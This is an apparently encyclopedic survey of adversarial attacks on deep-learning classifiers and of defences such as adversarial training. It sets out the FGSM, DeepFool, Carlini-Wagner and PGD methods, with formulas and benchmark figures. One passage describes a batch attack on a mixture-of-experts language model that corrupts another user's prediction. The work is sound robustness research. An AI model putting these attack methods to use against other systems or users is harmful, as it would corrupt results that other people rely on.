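# Adversarial attacks and defences in deep learning: perturbing single inputs and batches of samples

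## Attacks on one input, on many inputs, and through a shared batch

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog can make a network output "ostrich" while people still see a dog. Researchers have found the same weakness in systems that handle speech, text, video and malware. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

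### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Much of that work concerns classifiers. A classifier f takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of pixel values, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. The network computes a score for each label from them, and f(x) is the label with the highest score.

The loss, L(x, y), measures how wrong the network is on an input x whose true label is y. It is small when the network gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

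An attacker can run the same calculation on the input by holding the weights fixed and differentiating the loss with respect to x. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values a little, each in the direction that raises the loss, the small effects add up.

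### What counts as an adversarial example

Write δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. An adversarial example for an input x with true label y is then an input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and p specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

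The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. A common ℓ∞ budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. Two of the defences tested in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) were built for exactly that budget. An attacker who uses all of it on each of an image's 3,072 values makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 alone, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A model that withstands one kind of change may well fail against the other, so a robustness figure means little without a norm and an ε.

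*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case". The intention separates them from ordinary noise. Their small size is less essential, because it stands in for a condition that nobody can write down exactly, that a person would still give the input its old label. The NIST glossary's definition doesn't mention size and covers any modified test input that makes the model misbehave.

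An attacker can turn the definition into a search in two ways. One is to fix the budget ε and look for the δ that raises the loss most. The other is to look for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, argue that security testing calls for the fixed budget, because a real attacker has no reason to stop when the model barely errs and will use the rest of the budget to make it more confident in the wrong label. The smallest perturbation is more useful for studying how sensitive a model is.

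### The first findings

Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable. Vassilev and colleagues trace them further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious samples past it. They credited the nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli explain that this was a mistake. The attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too crude for this one, so its failure didn't show whether a better attack would succeed.

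Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient instead in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, though the paper dates from 2013). They trained several kinds of classifier to detect malicious PDFs from counts of the keywords in each file. Their attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. A linear classifier almost always failed after five to ten additions. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, but only because their output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless files, evasion rose sharply. The flat gradient had protected the networks from only one algorithm. The same pattern recurred in many later defences and is now called obfuscated gradients.

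Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at the same phenomenon with no attacker in mind. They wanted to know what deep networks had learned, and so looked for the smallest change that would move an image x to a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The changes that fooled the networks were almost invisible, though the researchers had expected something meaningful, such as an altered background or shape. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Random noise had far less effect. On two small networks for handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Some of the examples also fooled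 networks other than the one they were made for, with the share ranging from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder because fewer outcomes count as success. Most of the literature on deep networks uses "targeted" in this sense, but Biggio and Roli reserve it for attacks on a particular victim or set of inputs, and call attacks that aim for a particular wrong label "error-specific".

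In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and any defence around it. This is a strong assumption, but it gives the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Dong and colleagues divide this setting into cases where the attacker gets a probability for each label, cases where the attacker gets only the winning label, and cases where the attacker avoids most queries by building adversarial examples on a substitute model and hoping that they transfer. Even a black-box attacker knows that an image classifier reads pixels and roughly what it is meant to recognise.

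What the attacker can change also depends on when the attack happens. At test time, the model is already trained, so the attacker can alter only its inputs. Attacks on the training data, known as poisoning, are a separate problem and have their own methods and defences.

### Three kinds of attack

Test-time attacks differ in how many inputs share one perturbation and in whether they change the model's predictions for the inputs the attacker altered or for unaltered inputs.

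A per-sample attack computes a separate perturbation for each input, and the altered input is the one that the model gets wrong. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the attacker has n unrelated problems to solve:

for each i, maximise L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over δᵢ, subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the budget after each.

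A universal perturbation is one δ that causes errors when added to most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who introduced the idea, set it up as a pair of conditions:

find one δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least a share r of all inputs x.

In terms of the loss, this becomes

maximise L(x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + L(xₙ + δ, yₙ) over a single δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

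This problem is written like the per-sample problem, except that δ has no subscript because the same perturbation is added to every image. A per-sample attacker must solve a new problem for each new image, whereas an attacker with a universal perturbation can reuse it without further access to the model. In both cases, the model's errors occur on the altered images.

A cross-sample attack breaks that last link. Suppose a system processes inputs in batches, and a batch contains some inputs M from the attacker and some inputs V from other people. If the system's answer for one input can depend on its neighbours, the loss needs a third argument, L(x, y; B), where B is the whole batch. The attacker replaces M with altered inputs M′ so as to

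maximise the sum of L(x, y; M′ ∪ V) over all inputs x in V, by choice of M′.

To push one victim x* towards a chosen label t, the attacker would instead minimise L(x*, t; M′ ∪ V). Neither attack adds δ to the victims' inputs. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used both objectives against image classifiers that adjust themselves to each incoming batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, ran a similar attack on a language model. Their attacker controls all but one request in the batch and searches for text that makes the model predict the wrong next word for the remaining one.

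The perturbation budget matters less in a cross-sample attack. Its purpose is to make an altered input look normal to anyone who cares about that input's label, and here nobody need care how the model labels the attacker's own inputs. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues required only that each malicious image be a valid image, and treated a limit such as 8/255 as an extra constraint for attackers who must get past a human inspector. However, their attacker needs to know more. Solving the problem exactly as written requires seeing other people's inputs, and *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence for the same kind of system, describes an attacker who even knows the true labels of the batch. A real outsider would rarely have access to either the inputs or the labels.

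Older surveys have no category for attacks through a shared batch. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) divided attacks by "perturbation scope" into individual and universal, and their table listed only one universal attack. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) contrasted image-specific with universal attacks and added an intermediate kind, which uses one perturbation for all images of a chosen class. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) distinguished image-dependent from image-agnostic perturbations. All three surveys classified attacks by whether inputs share a perturbation, and did not need to classify them by whose predictions change, because every attack they covered targeted the predictions for the perturbed inputs themselves.

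The boundaries are not perfectly clean. In the attack of Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, the attacker corrupts the way a model adapts to its test batches, which is a cross-sample effect, but the errors are meant to appear only on inputs that carry a trigger of the attacker's choosing. (Their "sample-wise" refers to which inputs go wrong. It does not mean "per-sample" in the sense above.)

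### Why attacking a mini-batch is still a per-sample attack

The word "batch" causes some confusion, because nearly every attack on images runs on batches. A graphics processor (GPU) works fastest on many images at once, so a researcher will stack, say, 128 of them into a mini-batch and compute gradients for one summed loss:

L(x₁ + δ₁, y₁) + L(x₂ + δ₂, y₂) + … + L(xₙ + δₙ, yₙ).

Optimising this sum amounts to 128 separate attacks, one per image. The perturbation δ₁ appears only in the first term, so changing it doesn't affect the other 127, and the gradient of the sum with respect to δ₁ is the gradient of that term. Each perturbation also has its own budget. Apart from rounding and random starting points, the attack therefore finds the same δ₁ whether image 1 is attacked alone or with the others. Using the average loss instead of the sum divides every gradient by n, which doesn't affect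 a method that uses only the gradient's sign. Biggio and Roli make the same point in passing when they write that evasion samples "can be optimized one at a time, independently".

The search for a universal perturbation ties the terms together, since all of them contain the same δ. Once δ is fixed, the model's output for each image depends only on that image and δ.

The separation fails when the model itself computes something across the batch. Take an alarm that flags any reading more than 1 above the batch average. For the readings 4, 4, 4 and 6 the average is 4.5, and the alarm flags the 6. Now an attacker who controls one of the 4s changes it to 8. The average rises to 5.5 and the 6 passes unflagged, although nobody altered it. (The alarm flags the 8 instead, which may not bother the attacker at all.)

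Some network components make the output for one input depend on the rest of its batch. Batch normalisation can take its mean and variance from the current batch, and some language models route text to internal "experts" that can process only a limited amount from each batch. In such a model, the loss on image 1 also depends on δ₂, δ₃ and the rest, and a cross-sample attacker exploits this dependence. An ordinary deployed classifier avoids the problem because its normalisation layers use averages stored during training. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model to the unlabelled inputs it is receiving, usually makes predictions depend on the batch again. Wu and colleagues excluded the variants that adapt to one input at a time, because those still predict each input independently and so avoid the risk.

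### Measuring success

Three measures recur in the literature and are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An untargeted attack causes it to mislabel 480 of those 800. Of the 200 images it already mislabelled, 50 switch to a different wrong label and 150 keep the same one.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Result |
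|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 320 images still correct | 1,000 | 32% |
| Attack success rate | 480 images correct before and wrong after | 800 | 60% |
| Fooling rate | 530 images whose predicted label changed | 1,000 | 53% |

Robust accuracy reflects the model's ordinary mistakes as well as the effect of the attack. The untargeted attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it, excludes those ordinary mistakes, but their targeted rate divides by all the test images. The fooling rate, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for universal perturbations, compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, so it needs no true labels. Akhtar and colleagues, however, define the fooling rate as the share of adversarial images that the model gets wrong, which would give 68% for the same attack.

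Robust accuracy also depends on how one combines several attacks. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both breaks them all. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends scoring each example against all the attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) does so with four, counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The result is still only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a fifth attack might break more images.

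The success of a cross-sample attack must be measured on the inputs that nobody altered. When the attack targets a single victim input, the success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives that input the attacker's chosen label. When the attack aims to cause errors across the whole batch, the error rate on the unaltered inputs must be compared with the rate for the same inputs in a batch without the attacker's inputs, because the model would have misclassified some of them anyway.

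## Gradient attacks on a single image

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) and use it in different ways. The four attacks described here appeared between 2014 and 2017 and became standard tools. The fast gradient sign method and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed maximum size, while DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

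### One step along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε. If the loss were linear in x, this rule would solve the fixed-budget problem exactly, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

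The method needs only one gradient computation per image. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images with a perturbation budget of 0.25, and the network's average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6%. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits.

### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

Take a linear classifier that computes a score w·x + b from 3,072 pixel values and outputs "dog" if the score is positive. Suppose that the weights average 0.02 in absolute value and that ε is 8/255. The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one. Every pixel then pushes the score down by ε times the size of its weight, and the total shift is

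3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

A dog with a score of 1 ends up at −0.93 and loses its label.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035,

if all the weights are equally large, and a little more if they vary. To move the score from 1 to 0, random noise would need a deviation of about 29 times its typical size.

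The gap comes from the number of inputs, n. Pushes in the same direction add up in proportion to n, while random pushes grow only with √n, so the ratio between them is √n. This ratio would be about 3.5 with 12 inputs, is 55 here, and would be 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even though no pixel changes by more. This is also why training with random noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the fast gradient sign examples.

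The loss of a deep network is curved, so a direction computed at x becomes less useful further from x. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites error rates of about 63% to 69% for the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Making the budget sixteen times as large raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

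### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Szegedy and colleagues had already searched for the smallest successful change, but with a slow general-purpose optimiser. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a faster way by starting from the linear case. With a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and two labels, the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest path to it runs at right angles:

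δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w.

For the dog image, with a score of 1 and weights of equal magnitude, this changes each pixel by about 0.016, or four brightness steps, which is half the budget used above.

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current point, with the gradient in place of w, moves to where the boundary would be under that approximation, and computes a new gradient there. It stops when the label changes. Because the search often ends almost exactly on the boundary, the researchers multiplied the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

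With many labels, the algorithm estimates the distance to each rival label k as

|f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂,

where f_k is the score for label k and y is the label the network gave the original image. It then steps towards the nearest rival. The attacker therefore has no say in which wrong label comes out. The search is greedy, and nothing guarantees that it finds the smallest perturbation.

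On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool because the older method was designed for the ℓ∞ norm and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. Szegedy's optimiser is a fairer comparison. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, DeepFool's perturbations were nearly the same size as the optimiser's (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took about a second per image and the optimiser took more than 50.

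### Carlini and Wagner: a better objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to slow optimisation and asked what exactly the attacker should optimise. Their ℓ2 attack aims for a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ).

Zᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. With κ = 0, g is positive while any other label has a higher logit than t, and zero once t has the highest. After that, only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger κ requires t's logit to exceed all the others by a margin.

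The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack fails to reach the target label, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for a good value in 20 rounds, each with 10,000 optimisation steps. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimised v without any constraint. They also proposed starting from several random points near the image, in case one search got stuck.

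Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the loss g and found that the best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, did badly. They argued that probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very fast, so no single weight c on g suits the whole search. With one loss based on the target class's probability, the average c was about a million. Logits change much more steadily.

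On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On an ImageNet network, it reached randomly chosen target labels every time. The fast gradient sign method reached the target label for only 2% of images, but an attack that repeated small sign steps did so for 99%.

### Projected gradient descent

Repeated sign steps are the core of PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into the standard fixed-budget attack. It starts at a random point x⁰ within the budget and repeats

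xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, it shortens any perturbation longer than ε. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved loss.

The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could in principle stop at a low one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that a few isolated ones could exist. They used PGD to generate examples for adversarial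 training.

### When PGD misses an example that exists

Images with similar losses can get different labels, because a small difference can decide whether an image crosses the decision boundary. The table gives the accuracy of an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained, under attacks with a budget of 0.3. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 98.8%.

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
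|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | none | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and the weakest, a one-step attack, lowered it by 3.2. Running only the one-step attack would have missed two thirds of the failures the strongest attack caused.

Step size and number of steps have to be chosen together. The 40-step attack used steps of 0.01, but a pixel that starts at −0.3 needs 60 such steps to reach +0.3, so some pixels may not get there. If the step size α is at least 2ε, every step moves each pixel to one end of its range, and the attack can jump back and forth over a peak without settling on it. Auto-PGD, a later version, adjusts the step size as it runs.

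Random restarts help when one starting point leads to a poor local maximum of the loss, because the attack needs only one successful run. In the table, 20 starts of 40 steps each were a stronger attack than one start of 100 steps, but took eight times as much computation.

The choice of loss also affects whether an attack succeeds. When a network is very confident in the true label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero, in which case the attack makes no progress. This happened with defensive distillation, a defence whose training procedure made the logits roughly 100 times larger. Earlier attacks found almost no adversarial examples, but Carlini and Wagner, working with logits, found one for every image. Scaling the logits back down should also have made the fast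 gradient sign method work, but it didn't, and they couldn't explain why. A logit loss isn't always stronger than cross-entropy. On the MNIST network in the table, 40 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss left 94.0% accuracy, slightly more than cross-entropy did.

### Why such examples exist

The linear arithmetic above was also the first popular explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear overall, are built from parts that designers keep nearly linear to make them easier to train, so small changes add up much as they do in a linear model. The main evidence was the success of their one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner added some support by finding that the target class's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example.

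Many networks are exactly linear inside each of a large number of small regions and bend only at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict form of the linear explanation, under which an image and its fast gradient sign example would lie in the same region. It found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper calls the linear explanation falsified. That seems too strong, because a network's output can bend slightly at many borders and still be nearly linear along the path, which is enough for the effects of many small pixel changes to add up.

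Linearity also leaves something out. It accounts for how small changes can have a large effect, but not for why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns really do predict the label. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call any function φ that turns an image into a number a feature. It is useful if

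the average of y · φ(x) over the data is above zero,

and robustly useful if

the average of the lowest value of y · φ(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is also above zero.

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make the feature indicate the wrong label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns non-robust features along with features such as ears and tails.

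To test this, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another label at random, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary trained network answer "cat".
3. Store the image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

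The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. It should have done no better than guessing if the perturbations were meaningless glitches of the first network.

Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations might contain traces of features people recognise, such as a cat's outline. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. His objection applies less to a second version of the experiment, in which the original class determines the new label. For example, every dog might be labelled a cat and every cat a ship. A network that relied on the visible content would then consistently give wrong answers, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

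Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way. A new network trained on these examples learns almost nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% and 33.4% in the two versions, fairly close to the original results, while non-transferable ones gave 11.3% and 7.8%. So at least some adversarial examples are bugs, which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for in a footnote. They claimed only that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

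To measure how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked how much each adversarial image changed the copies' outputs. About 40% of the successful examples barely changed those outputs at a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. PGD at the usual budget thus seems to work almost entirely through features that separately trained networks share. This test assumes that a perturbation that barely changes the copies' outputs doesn't alter the real features, and the researchers expect that assumption to fail for some architectures.

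*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that non-robust features are largely useless to networks that learn without labels, and concludes that they are shortcuts specific to training with labels. That may be right, but most classifiers under attack are trained with labels, so attacks can still exploit these shortcuts.

The mislabelled-data result also holds outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label version of the experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, the new network reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the test images, such networks fell to only slightly above chance on most of the sets. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause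 Training Data Privacy*, pushed face-recognition networks towards non-robust features to stop attackers from reconstructing the training faces. The networks became easier to fool, as expected, but stayed more accurate than networks with earlier privacy defences, which suggests that the features carry real information.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap slightly. An attacker can make small changes to many unrelated features so that the overlaps add up on one target, just as small pixel changes add up in the linear example. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence for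 full-sized networks is indirect because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. The superposition and features accounts can both be true, since the overlapping features may be the useful ones.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the shape of the classes instead. They collected images to which a CIFAR-10 network gives a chosen label with over 90% confidence, most of which look like noise to people. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 20. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to every image, including any photograph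 of a dog. In a simplified model, the squared distance between a random point and the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from a few to the maximum. The remaining ℓ2 distance of about 7 is four times what an 8/255 budget allows, so the model captures the trend but not the size of real perturbations. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 18 networks, in which those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This correlation doesn't show whether lower-dimensional regions make a network robust or robust training reduces their dimension.

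## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

If networks fail because they rely on patterns an attacker can change, one remedy is to change those patterns during training and have the network learn the right answer anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with one-step attacks in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues made the defence much stronger in 2017 by using PGD instead.

Adversarial training has held up better under re-testing than any other defence. RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores published models with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists Mądry's CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An undefended network scores 0%, and three other defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3%. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below are for the same dataset, budget and attacks.

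### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average over training pairs (x, y) of max L_θ(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner problem is the attacker's. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each image within the budget. (To defend against universal perturbations, the trainer can search for one δ shared by many images instead.) With settings that are common today, one training step goes like this:

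1. Take a mini-batch of, say, 1,024 images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights slightly, throw the perturbations away and move on to the next mini-batch.

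The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because they are tailored to the network's current weights. If training reused an old set, the network could learn to classify those particular images correctly and stay vulnerable to others.

Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that when the weights change very slightly, the maximum loss changes by the same amount as the loss at the current worst δ. The theorem assumes the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD finds only a good local one, so the gradient is approximate.

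### How TRADES separates accuracy from robustness

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may have been wrong about the original image already, or it may have been right until the attack changed its answer. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues built their 2019 method, TRADES, on this split:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

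L_θ(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), with the maximum again over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term is calculated without the attack, and the second without the correct label. β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

Suppose a network gives a dog photograph a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "cat", and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. Mądry's loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. In TRADES, the first term is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. Multiplying the divergence by β = 5, a common setting, brings the total to 1.24, almost all of it due to the change in the prediction. If the network instead gives "dog" only 10% both before and after the attack, the divergence is zero, and only the first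 term, at 2.30, pushes the network towards the right answer.

On RobustBench, the original TRADES network scores 53.08%, nine points more than Mądry's network of the same architecture, though its clean accuracy (its accuracy on unattacked images) is about two points lower. The new loss may not account for all of the improvement. In 2020, Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% with Mądry's loss on a wider network by stopping the training before robust accuracy on unseen images began to fall. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) trained the same small network with each loss, and Mądry's scored higher, at 48.96% against 46.99% for TRADES.

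In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that raising β in TRADES from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without the expected gain in robustness. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. According to Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues found that some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate in TRADES produce obfuscated gradients, which make the network seem more robust than it is when tested with a weak attack.

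### From 44% to 75%

The table lists the main advances. The last row comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, and the others come from RobustBench. The 2024 result is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. WideResNets are a family of image networks, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width.

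| Year | Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD examples | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
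| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 50 million synthetic images, longer training | Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Extra training data improved robustness more than larger networks did. In 2020, Sven Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with extra photographs and 57.14% without them, a difference of almost nine points. With the extra photographs, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to the larger network added only about three points.

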